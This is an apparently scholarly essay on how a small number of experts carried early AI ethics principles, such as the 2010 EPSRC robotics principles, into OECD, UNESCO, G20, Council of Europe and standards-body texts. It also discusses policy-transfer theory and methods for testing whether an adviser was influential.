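# How a Small Number of Experts Carried Early AI Principles into International Norms

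## AI principles, soft law and the bodies that adopt them

AI principles are short statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as that a system should be transparent or that someone should be accountable for what it does. They have no legal force of their own. Between 2010 and 2021, such statements moved from national workshops and ministries into technical standards, and then into texts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of 38 mostly wealthy states), the G20 group of large economies, the European Union, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. A few advisers and officials appear at several of these stages. Did they shape what dozens of governments agreed about AI, or would the texts have been much the same without them?

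Procedure partly explains how a small number of experts carried early AI principles into international norms, because advisers can influence a text only where a body's rules give them access to it.

The transparency principle in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) begins, "AI Actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems." AI actors are the organisations and people who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. They should help the public understand what AI systems can and cannot do, and make people aware when they are dealing with one, including at work. They should also give a plain account of the data and logic behind an output, and enough information for a person harmed by the output to challenge it. Most of these duties are qualified. The information need only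 be "appropriate to the context", and the plain account is due only "where feasible and useful". A hospital and a games company could therefore both claim to comply while doing very different things, and governments with quite different laws could endorse the same principle.

### Why soft law came first

A text like this is soft law, a norm that states or organisations agree to but that no court can enforce directly. Governments started with soft law partly because they did not know what they would be regulating. In the preamble to the Recommendation, the OECD members acknowledged that future applications of AI "may be hard to foresee", and they wanted a standard flexible enough to last. They also wanted to preserve firms' incentives to innovate, which a premature statute might have damaged.

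Soft law also had the advantage of speed. The OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group in May 2018, and the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation a year later. UNESCO's member states asked for a text in November 2019 and adopted one in November 2021. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began studying a binding instrument in September 2019 and adopted a treaty in May 2024, but the treaty had still not entered into force in October 2026. Soft law is quicker to amend, too. When the OECD's definition of an AI system needed rewording to cover generative AI, the committee approved a new definition on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

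The other attraction was that reluctant governments could accept it. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records an example. Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, arguing that the Recommendation was non-binding and that everyone understood national law would still apply. That answer would not have been available if the text had been a treaty.

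A drawback of soft law is that a government can adhere to it and then do little. A 2024 report to the OECD Council concluded that adherents were implementing the OECD's AI Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy, but the committee was reviewing its own text and may have been lenient.

### Who drafts, who votes and what binds

A research council, a public body that funds science, has the simplest procedure. It invites academics and others to write guidance, then publishes it without a vote by states. The guidance is not binding unless the council makes it a condition of a grant.

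Standards bodies are far more formal. A technical standard is a specification that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. At the British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body, committees draft the text, take public comments and agree on the final version by consensus. Trade associations, professional institutes, consumer groups and government departments nominate most of the committee members.

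IEEE, the international engineers' association, is more open to individuals. Under IEEE's (2024) rules for working groups of individual members, any interested person who meets the procedural requirements may state a position, have the group consider it, and appeal if the outcome does them direct harm. When the draft goes to ballot, no single interest category may dominate the vote. A standing committee supervises the project throughout under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, and the Standards Board gives final approval. No government has to agree at any point, so an academic can help draft a standard and vote on it in their own name.

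At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts draft standards in working groups, but national bodies such as BSI vote on them. Under the directives ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a proposal needs a simple majority of the participating national bodies that vote, unless the directives set another threshold. An expert who wants an idea in an ISO standard must persuade the working group and then many national committees whose members have never met the expert.

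The G7, a club of seven large advanced economies, and the wider G20 have no charter and do not vote. Officials from the country that holds the year's presidency prepare a declaration, negotiators from the other governments amend it until nobody objects, and ministers or leaders issue it. Much of the power lies in choosing the subject. The political scientist Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the G7's early work on AI to the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies of 2016 to 2018, which each put the topic on the agenda. The resulting commitments are political and fairly flexible. For example, when the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, it accepted that jurisdictions might implement the code differently.

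OECD Recommendations have a firmer basis in the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), which gives each member one vote and requires the mutual agreement of all members. A member that abstains does not block a recommendation, but the recommendation then does not apply to that member. A committee of government delegates prepares the draft, which for AI was based on an expert group's paper. The Council, on which every member sits, then adopts it. Unlike an OECD Decision, a Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to implement. Non-member states can also adhere, and Natorski counts nine of them among the AI Recommendation's 47 adherents in 2024.

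Since one member can hold up an OECD text, drafters have to write with the most reluctant government in mind. A government representative told Natorski in an anonymous interview that the South Korean chair guided the AI talks towards a framework the United States could accept. One anonymous interview is weak evidence, but the voting rule makes the account plausible.

UNESCO's formal threshold is lower. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a simple majority of the General Conference, in which each member state has one vote, to adopt a recommendation, and a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention. Each member state must submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the session and later report on what it did, but it does not have to comply with the recommendation.

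UNESCO's members negotiated the AI Recommendation by consensus. Twenty-four independent experts, whom the Director-General appointed with regard to geographical balance, wrote a first version in six weeks in the spring of 2020 and revised it after a public consultation. Forty-eight member states sent comments, which the secretariat worked into the draft in January and February 2021. About 300 participants, from 102 member states and 49 observers, then met online in April and June to negotiate the text. They made so little progress in April that they added twelve days of consultations between the sessions, in which they dealt with more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

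According to the UNESCO rapporteur's account, states struck out language that would have made access to information a right, but elsewhere they argued at length and then returned to the tabled wording. For example, a paragraph on proportionality that they could not settle in April passed in June exactly as drafted, after the objectors withdrew their amendments. The chair's method helped preserve the existing text. Only amendments on matters of substance and of high importance to a country qualified for discussion, and when Iran submitted one after the deadline, the chair could not take it up. States that lost an argument could have their concern noted in the report, as Russia and Iran repeatedly did.

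The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only instrument in this range that creates binding law between states, and it binds only those that ratify it. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, negotiators from the Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries wrote the treaty, with industry, academia and civil society present as observers. But Natorski reports that governments excluded the observers from the most sensitive part of the negotiation at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public.

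The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member and so does not count towards the three. Even if four more ratifications had followed immediately, the treaty could not have taken effect before 2027.

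The convention is binding, but it still lets parties choose how they deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, Ukraine that it would take "other appropriate measures", and the EU that it would rely on its own AI Act. The AI Act is a statute backed by a regulator and penalties. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement against AI models to 2 August 2026.

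### Four roles

People come to these bodies in different capacities, and the capacity settles what they can do there.

An independent adviser is someone a body invites for their knowledge, and does not speak for a government or employer. The 24 experts at UNESCO were advisers who wrote the first draft but could not vote on the final version. A national delegate speaks for a state, usually on instructions from a ministry, and can agree to a text or block it.

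Secretariat officials work for the organisation. OECD and UNESCO staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and they have no vote. They prepare agendas, summarise discussions and merge comments into the next draft. At UNESCO, they spent two months working alone on proposals from 48 states. Corporate and civil-society representatives speak for a firm, an industry, a trade union or a cause. In intergovernmental meetings they can usually speak but not take part in decisions. For example, an association of university teachers asked UNESCO's negotiators for more direct support for teachers. In a standards body, the same representatives may well have a vote.

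The line between adviser and delegate blurs in expert groups. The terms of reference for the OECD's present network of AI experts, which grew out of its 2018 group, allow each member country to nominate up to two experts to a group. Business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community have their own nominating committees. All the experts are supposed to exercise judgement without regard to their nominators' interests. They are unpaid, do not represent the OECD and cannot issue official guidance. The secretariat drafts their reports and selects their co-chairs in consultation with member countries. An expert nominated by a ministry is therefore formally an adviser, though the ministry may reasonably expect to hear its own views. Experts who change jobs must tell the secretariat and the nominating body, which may then send a replacement. One can therefore learn little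 from a name on a membership list without knowing in what capacity the person served, and the same person could be an adviser in one body and a delegate in another.

Natorski argues that the variety of participants is somewhat deceptive, because states have the decisive say at each step. He says they set the agenda, negotiate the commitment and take charge of carrying it out, while everyone else is consulted early and informally. The rules of the intergovernmental bodies support him on voting. They leave others more room to influence the drafting, since delegates at both the OECD and UNESCO started from a draft that an expert group had already written.

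### Timeline, 2010 to 2026

| Date | Body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | UK research councils | Expert workshop drafts principles for robotics |
| April 2016 | BSI | Publishes BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots |
| 2016 | G7 | Ministers discuss AI under Japan's presidency |
| December 2016 | IEEE | Releases the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| 2017 | OECD | Holds the conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" |
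| June 2018 | G7 | Leaders issue the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of AI |
| September 2018 | OECD | Expert group on AI begins work |
| April 2019 | European Commission | Expert group publishes *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD | Council adopts the Recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 | Leaders welcome AI principles drawn from the OECD text |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | Founding governments launch the partnership |
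| November 2021 | UNESCO | General Conference adopts the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| 2023 | G7 | Hiroshima Process adopts guiding principles and a code of conduct |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD | Council revises the Recommendation |
| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe | Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention |
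| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Governments and companies adopt separate texts |
| 13 June 2024 | European Union | Parliament and Council sign the AI Act |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | More than 60 countries endorse a statement; the US and UK decline |
| 15 May 2026 | European Union | Ratifies the Council of Europe convention |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | AI Act rules on AI models become enforceable |

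## How policies travel, and how to test an adviser's influence

The OECD adopted its AI principles three years after BSI published its guide to the ethical design of robots. The dates alone do not show whether the OECD's drafters took anything from the guide, or whether a particular person brought it to their attention. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in areas like pensions, pollution and tobacco, and their concepts and tests apply reasonably well to AI principles.

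### Policy transfer

Policy transfer is the use of a policy, idea or text from one place or body to make policy in another. Benson and Jordan (2011) credit a 1996 review by the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh with helping to establish it as a research subject. In *Learning from abroad*, Dolowitz and Marsh (2000) define transfer to include ideas as well as institutions, and borrowing from the past as well as from other countries.

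Their framework is a set of questions about any case. Who took part, and why? What did they transfer, where did they find it, and how closely did they follow the original? What helped or hindered them, and did the borrowed policy work? With AI principles, it is fairly easy to identify what was transferred, because the texts are public and contain ideas rather than budgets or agencies, but much harder to identify who transferred it.

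Governments' motives for adopting policies from abroad range from voluntary to coerced. At the voluntary end, officials look abroad for something better than what they have and choose it on its merits. Others choose under pressure, for instance because they fear their country will look backward without an AI strategy. Pressure becomes obligation when a treaty requires them to adopt a policy or a lender makes it a condition of a loan. At the far end, a stronger power imposes it. AI principles belong near the voluntary end, since nobody can compel a state to endorse soft law, but a government that signs mainly because its neighbours have signed is not judging the text on its merits.

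Policymakers who borrow from a text may copy it, emulate it by keeping the idea and changing the details, combine it with other sources, or take only inspiration from it. *Transfer and translation of policy* (Stone, 2012) says that straightforward copying of legislation is unusual because the people who pass an idea on also alter it. This makes an adviser's influence harder to detect, since anyone can compare a copied sentence with its source but can trace inspiration only if somebody wrote it down.

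Dolowitz and Marsh also give three reasons why transfers fail. In an uninformed transfer, the borrowers know too little about how the policy works where it came from. In an incomplete transfer, they leave out something that made it work. In an inappropriate transfer, they overlook how far their own economy, politics or society differs from the original setting. Suppose a ministry adopts a transparency principle from a country where a regulator can demand a company's records. If the ministry has no such regulator, it has copied the principle without the power that made it enforceable.

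People can also comply with a transferred policy without being persuaded by it. *Transfer Agents and Global Networks in the 'Transnationalisation' of Policy* (Stone, 2004) describes a Canadian aid project on the Dnipro river in Ukraine. The funder required the project's partners to report on women's participation. The Ukrainian partners mostly remained sceptical, and many denied there was a problem, but they filed the reports for tactical reasons. A state's signature on a set of AI principles is similarly weak evidence that anyone in its government has changed their mind.

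Stone's main addition to the framework is the transfer agent, a person, network or organisation that helps policy ideas pass between governments or other bodies. Examples include an adviser who takes a text from one committee to another, a foundation that pays for research and a think tank that brings officials together. Stone pointed out that transfer agents can belong to neither the exporting nor the importing country, whereas early studies had described transfer as an exchange between the two. These agents include international organisations, think tanks, consultancies, law firms and banks. In the later article, Stone adds that non-state agents are better at "soft" transfer, the spread of broad ideas and norms, while officials do more of the "hard" transfer of laws and administrative tools. Soft transfer is frequent and quick, but the ideas become institutions much less often.

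One objection to the framework is that it makes borrowing look too orderly. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* criticises the assumption that the process follows a logical series of steps, with a beginning, an end and a finite number of participants. For example, once UNESCO's staff had merged the comments of dozens of states into one draft, it would have been hard to tell where each phrase came from.

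### Epistemic communities

An adviser rarely works alone, and the best-known theory of expert influence is about groups. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international cooperation, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

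- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what would follow from each remedy
- standards for deciding whether a claim in their field is valid
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off

These criteria exclude most groups that lobby governments. Economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

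The theory depends on uncertainty. A government that does not understand a problem cannot know what it should want, although international relations scholars often assume that states know their interests and pursue them. In the 1980s, ministers had to decide how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer, and they could not work out their interests without asking scientists. Experts consulted in this way can explain causes, identify likely winners and losers, and rule out options as unworkable, leaving ministers with fewer to choose from. The OECD members who wrote that AI's future applications "may be hard to foresee" faced similar uncertainty.

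Haas acknowledged that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and can blame them if it goes wrong. Piana (2026) hypothesizes in *Speaking Science to Law* that rulers rely more on scientific language when their legal and political legitimacy is weak. Haas also found that governments tend to decide on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions.

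*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collects further objections from later critics. They argue that researchers take experts' access to decision-makers for granted, that experts may be serving their careers or their countries, and that experts end up bargaining like everyone else. One critic, Claire Dunlop, complained that Haas never said which of the four criteria matters most.

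Cross responds that epistemic communities vary in strength depending on how cohesive they are. Cohesion comes from demanding selection and training, frequent meetings (especially informal ones), shared professional norms and a common culture. In Cross's example, senior military officials in the EU often stay away from a meeting when their capitals have instructed them to break an existing consensus, and send their deputies to read out the instructions.

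Cross makes three other changes that matter for AI. Members need not be scientists, since diplomats and judges have expertise too. A government may convene the group, provided the group then acts independently. And uncertainty is normal in international politics, so experts can have influence without a crisis, though more uncertainty does not reliably give them more influence. These changes let the concept cover far more cases, but they also make it harder to refute, because almost any committee of professionals who get on well will qualify to some degree.

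Do the people who advised on AI ethics qualify? They clearly had a common policy enterprise, since they met in order to write principles.

They agreed less on values. Nearly all of them would endorse fairness, but that does not settle whether a company should accept a less accurate system to make it fairer, or whether police should use face recognition at all. The OECD's rules bring business and trade union nominees into the same expert groups, and these nominees are unlikely to agree on such questions.

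The advisers have disagreed more about causes. Some blame biased data and careless deployment for most of the harm, others the concentration of power in a few firms, and others the prospect of systems that people cannot control. Each diagnosis leads to a different remedy. Even the belief that transparency makes organisations accountable is open to dispute. Das and Guha (2026) point out in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* that publishing information about a system does not necessarily enable anyone to understand or contest it.

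Shared standards of validity are the hardest criterion to meet. Atmospheric chemists could test their claims about ozone against measurements, but experts from different fields judge a proposed AI principle in different ways. A lawyer checks it against human-rights law, an engineer asks whether anyone can build and measure it, and a philosopher looks for counterexamples. No experiment can settle which of these tests should take priority.

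By Haas's definition, AI ethics advisers as a whole were not an epistemic community, though some smaller groups among them may have been. Nicola Palladino has used the concept to study the European Commission's expert group. Haas's criteria may also require more coherence than a community needs. Adler (1992) found that the American arms-control experts who shaped a treaty on missile defences were several factions with common ground against their rivals.

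According to Cross's summary of the research, experts tend to persuade when they reach the people who decide, when they shape the terms of the early debate rather than the final decision, when their aims fit the institution's existing norms, and when they have respected quantitative data on a natural system. AI ethics advisers often arrived early and asked for things the institutions already favoured, such as respect for human rights. But they had little quantitative data, and their subject was social. Their influence should therefore appear more in the vocabulary and headings of the texts than in any duty that would have burdened a government.

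### Norm entrepreneurs

Some advisers are better described as norm entrepreneurs, people or states that campaign to make a new standard of conduct accepted. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) made the norm entrepreneur central to its account of how new standards spread. One of its examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the wounded left on the battlefield at Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for their protection, which led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Dunant had no special expertise, but he had a conviction and built an organisation to promote it.

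In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm passes through three stages. Norm entrepreneurs first persuade a critical mass of states, roughly a third of the total, although some states count for more than others. Other governments then join in a cascade because they want to look legitimate or avoid embarrassment. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

This model suits AI principles in one respect. A claim such as "people should know when they are talking to a machine" is moral rather than scientific, so its advocates do not need a shared theory of causes. The model also implies that an individual's importance changes over time. A campaigner may be essential to winning over the first few governments but make no difference to the next forty, which are following each other. Campaigners also need a receptive audience, and Stone cites Amitav Acharya's argument that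 "norm brokers" achieve nothing without "norm takers".

The main weakness is the choice of cases. Scholars usually start from a norm that succeeded and work back to the person who championed it. They seldom study equally energetic people whose norms failed, so campaigning looks more effective than it is.

### Why texts come to look alike

Researchers study policy diffusion, the spread of a policy across many adopters, as a pattern rather than case by case. They usually distinguish four mechanisms. In learning, governments adopt a policy because they have seen it work elsewhere. In competition, they adopt it to avoid losing trade or investment to a rival. In coercion, a stronger state or an organisation makes them adopt it. In emulation, they copy what respected countries do because it has come to seem proper.

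These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from outside. Aydin observes in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that one often cannot say whether a government had a foreign model imposed on it, imitated it without much thought, or learned from it. Learning has been especially hard to demonstrate. Gilardi (2010) quotes an earlier assessment in *Who Learns from What?* that systematic evidence of it was limited despite decades of study. Gilardi thinks this may be too gloomy and suggests that researchers were looking for the wrong lesson, because governments also watch how a policy affects the politicians who adopt it. States had few results to learn from when they endorsed AI principles in 2019, so emulation and competition are the likelier mechanisms.

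All four mechanisms require something to pass from one body to another. But texts can converge without such contact, so a researcher must rule out three rival explanations before crediting an adviser.

Two AI texts may both call for transparency and accountability because they drew on common older sources, even if neither set of drafters had seen the other's work. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines already contained principles of openness and accountability, and drafters may also have taken the words from human-rights law or medical ethics.

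State interest is another possible explanation. If the most influential governments already wanted light, flexible principles that would not burden their companies, they would have agreed on something similar whoever advised them. They may also have chosen advisers likely to recommend such principles, in which case the advice and the outcome match because the same officials selected both.

Vague wording is the remaining alternative explanation for a principle's spread. When many governments accept a duty as heavily qualified as the OECD's on transparency, they may do so because of the qualifications rather than the person who proposed it.

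Das and Guha's study shows that similarity can be misleading evidence of diffusion. They compared 8,368 records from 17 public registers of government AI systems, covering 72 countries, and found that the registers shared a core of descriptive fields. To test whether governments were copying the latest model, they measured how much each pair of registers overlapped in the information requested, and checked whether registers adopted within two years of each other were more alike than those adopted further apart. They found no significant difference, and no clear clustering by region. With so few registers, the study could have missed a modest effect, and a register is not a statement of principles. But their reasoning also applies to principles. Registers may resemble one another because officials everywhere face the same administrative problem and have a limited vocabulary for describing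 AI. Das and Guha argue that showing diffusion requires evidence of a relationship, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is a way of looking for that evidence by testing a causal claim about one case, checking the evidence for each step in the supposed chain. For an adviser, the chain might be that the adviser knew the earlier text, had access to the later drafters, put the idea to them, and persuaded them to write it in, and that the wording then survived negotiation. Because every step must hold, the whole claim is less likely to be true than any single step. If each of the five steps were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chain would be only about 33% likely.

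Some tests are better at refuting a claim and others at confirming it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named these hoop tests and smoking-gun tests in the 1990s. A true claim has to pass a hoop test. For example, if an adviser is supposed to have persuaded a committee in person, they must have met some of its members, and if they never did, the claim fails. Passing proves little, because many other people met those members too. An example of a smoking-gun test is looking for a note in which the drafter says "we took this paragraph from the British text". Finding one would come close to proving a claim of influence, but not finding one would not refute it, since most drafters never write such notes.

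Suppose that, before looking at the files, a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a committee borrowed a paragraph from an earlier text. The researcher then finds a copy of that text in the committee's papers. Assume that such a copy would turn up in 60% of cases where a committee had borrowed and in 10% of cases where it had not, perhaps because somebody circulated the text and nobody used it. Out of 100 such committees, 30 would have borrowed, and 18 of them would have the copy. Of the 70 that had not borrowed, 7 would also have it. So 18 of the 25 committees with a copy, or 72%, would have borrowed.

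The table adds two pieces of evidence, each considered alone, with the same starting point of 30%. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of it if they borrowed | Chance of it if they did not | Probability of borrowing if found | Probability of borrowing if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author of the earlier text attended a meeting (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| A copy of the earlier text is in the committee's papers | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
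| A drafter's note names the earlier text as the source (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

The results depend on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 40% after finding the copy. The last column also assumes that the researcher could search the files properly. If the committee's papers are closed, the failure to find anything is not evidence either way.

Nobody can measure probabilities like these for a real negotiation, so attaching them to the history of AI principles would be falsely precise. The arithmetic is useful because anyone doing it has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the adviser had made no difference. People who describe an adviser as influential tend to skip that question.

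### Five checks on a claim of influence

Haas advised researchers to identify the members of a community and their beliefs, trace what they did, show how it affected decision-makers at particular moments, and look for credible outcomes that their influence had prevented. For one person and one text, this method amounts to five checks.

| Check | Question | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
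| Access | Did the person have a role, or a contact, through which they could affect the text? | A "no" is nearly fatal to the claim; a "yes" is common and proves little |
| Timing | Did the idea reach the drafters before they settled the wording? | The same |
| Textual trace | Does the later text share distinctive wording, order or omissions with the earlier one? | Can be strong evidence of borrowing, but not of who was responsible |
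| Decision-maker's testimony | Does someone who drafted, negotiated or approved the text credit the person? | Strong if it is specific, dates from the time and comes from someone with nothing to gain |
| Counterfactual | What would the text probably have said without the person? | Decides whether the influence mattered |

The more unusual a textual trace is, the stronger the evidence of influence. The word "accountability" appearing in two documents is almost no evidence, because hundreds of others use it too. An odd phrase, an unexpected order or a shared mistake is much stronger evidence, unless it also appears in an older text that both sets of drafters could have read.

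The hardest thing to check is what would have happened without the adviser, since nobody can rerun a negotiation. Haas recommends comparing organisations where the experts were active with others where they were not, and comparing the same organisation before they arrived and after they left. If a body that had no contact with an adviser adopted the same principle at about the same time, the adviser was probably not necessary to it. An adviser may also have had partial influence, less than a biography might suggest, if the principle would otherwise have arrived two years later or with weaker wording.

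An adviser's own account is not enough to satisfy any of the five checks. Even honest advisers can overestimate their part, because they remember what they proposed and can see that the final text resembles it, but seldom see the other submissions that proposed the same thing. They also have reasons to claim credit. In the United Kingdom's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which guides public research funding for universities, impact beyond academia counted for 25% of the result, so a university could gain money and reputation from a professor's influence on an international standard.

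Repetition makes the problem worse. A claim may begin in an adviser's CV and then appear in a university press release, a conference biography and a newspaper profile, so that one source looks like four. In the invented example, a researcher who mistook a second copy of the same document for independent evidence would raise their confidence from 72% to 94%, even though the copy added no information.

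Decision-makers are better witnesses, but they have motives too. An official may thank an outside expert out of courtesy, or credit one to make a political bargain look like science. An anonymous interview, like Natorski's about the OECD talks, lets people speak frankly but prevents others from checking what they said. Dated drafts, minutes and emails are usually more reliable than either side's recollections, because their writers did not yet know which text would become important.

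## 2010 to 2016: British robot principles reach the standards bodies

Britain's first principles for robotics came out of a meeting at a hotel in the New Forest at the end of September 2010. Two UK research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), had invited the participants. Two of the people who drafted the principles blogged about it the same week, so there is good dated evidence for the start of this history. Winfield (2010), in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, counted about 25 people, mostly roboticists and AI researchers but also academics from law, psychology, philosophy and the arts. The idea for the meeting came from an EPSRC panel discussion in November 2009.

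Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, later helped write a British standard and chaired the group that wrote an international one, so he is the easiest person to follow from one body to the next.

### A meeting with no required result

The councils were worried about public opinion. Bryson (2016) reports in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that participants heard the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, which would severely threaten the economy. Officials also wanted to counter people who had been promoting fear of robots in the media.

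But they did not ask for a document. Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thinks the organisers originally wanted only the discussion, or perhaps only to be able to say they had held it. The academics wanted something to show for their time, and everyone spent much of the last day drafting.

The lawyer Lilian Edwards scribbled an early version of the principles on the back of an envelope. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, Edwards (2010) set out three rules and credited Winfield with the idea of addressing them to roboticists instead of robots. A small subgroup that included Winfield and Bryson added two more, one on transparency and one on attributing responsibility.

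The EPSRC put the finished text online in 2011, and Winfield (2011) described it as a draft meant to start a debate. Fourteen people signed it: Winfield, Bryson and Edwards; the computing and robotics researchers Margaret Boden, Darwin Caldwell, Kerstin Dautenhahn, Paul Newman, Tom Rodden and Blay Whitby; Geoff Pegman of the company RU Robotics; the philosopher Tom Sorrell; Sarah Kember, from media studies; Mick Wallis, from performance studies; and Vivienne Parry, who chaired the workshop. Six years later, a journal reprinted it with only minor corrections as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017).

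The worry about genetically modified food remains in the published text, which contains seven "high-level messages" for roboticists besides the five principles. One warns that irresponsible colleagues could leave the whole field in the position of GM scientists, whose statements to the press no longer had any effect. Another promises to contact journalists who publish errors.

Bryson's account only partly supports the sceptical view that the councils wanted reassurance and would have got it from any similar group. She says it was the participants who insisted that robots are never legally responsible and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. The councils' representatives knew these positions would anger some of the researchers they funded.

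### Correcting Asimov

The novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. They also require it to obey humans and protect itself, unless doing so would break a higher-ranked law. Boden and colleagues objected that a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes. Their main objection was that the laws give duties to the robot rather than to the people who design and use it.

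Bryson explains the first three principles as corrections of Asimov's three laws. The other two were meant to make clear to users that a robot is a product.

| Principle | What it was meant to correct or add |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or harm people, except for reasons of national security. | Asimov forbids robots to harm people. A robot cannot be responsible for a killing, so the duty falls on its designers. |
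| 2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots, as far as practicable, to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. | Asimov tells robots to obey. Even obedience implies a moral agent, whereas a robot is ordinary technology under ordinary law. |
| 3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security. | Asimov tells robots to protect themselves. A robot has no self to protect, but people need protection from badly made robots. |
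| 4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. | No counterpart in Asimov. It is meant to stop people from investing too much in a machine. |
| 5. It should be clear which person has legal responsibility for a robot. | No counterpart in Asimov. It lets an injured person find someone to hold to account. |

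The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson writes that a rule against robots as tools for killing suited the pacifist wishes of most people present. But armed forces already used robots as weapons, and the group came to accept that it would have less influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. The exception appears in the draft Edwards posted on 1 October 2010, so the councils did not add it later.

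The group was stricter about self-defence. Edwards's draft allowed a robot "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". The group deleted a similar phrase because they did not want owners to arm robots against thieves or vandals, for example with built-in tasers. They acknowledged that this restriction went further than existing law.

The transparency principle was the hardest to word. Boden and colleagues were happy for a robot toy to seem intelligent, but they feared that a manufacturer might tell an attached owner that the toy had needs, and then charge for meeting them. They therefore wanted anyone dealing with a robot to be able to find out what it really is. For the fifth principle, they suggested a register of robots like the one for cars.

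### Objections to the principles

An anonymous reader of Edwards's blog asked why anyone needed the rules, since courts could hold designers or owners liable for what their robots did. Edwards agreed that the three original rules added nothing to the law and that the two later ones added only a little. Edwards said the rules were meant to guide designers and users and, above all, to reassure the public, which would make them at least partly public relations.

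Some roboticists objected to the ban on deception because a robot companion might relieve loneliness only if its owner believes that it cares. Bryson replied that experiments should test this. She thought deception was probably unnecessary, since people already become attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly cannot think. If experiments showed that it was necessary, people could debate whether the benefit justified it.

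Others complained that the same principle denies that a robot could ever be more than an ordinary machine. Bryson answers that AI is by definition an artefact, which she regards as incontrovertible. That shows people made the robot, but it does not settle whether the robot could suffer or deserve moral concern. Bryson addresses that possibility separately, arguing that nobody should build a robot that is a person, because somebody would then own a person.

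*Principles of robotics* also drew criticism for being vague about its subject. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* finds that it lacks a clear yet flexible definition of a robot, and judges the principles better suited to present technology than to future developments. Bryson accepts this limit, saying the principles are about practical policy for the present and do not try to settle what is possible.

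There was also disagreement about how easy the principles should be to change. After a workshop on them in April 2016, someone commented on the University of Oxford's *Principles of robotics* page that keeping a code of ethics open to debate is perhaps even more important than getting it right. Bryson wanted a way to update the principles, but thought a policy should be harder to change than to create, because otherwise it could not keep anyone on course. The 2017 reprint left all five principles unchanged.

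### BS 8611

BSI published BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices*, its guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016. Its contents list shows that, unlike a page of principles, the guide takes designers through a risk assessment, protective measures, design recommendations, checks that the measures work, and information for users.

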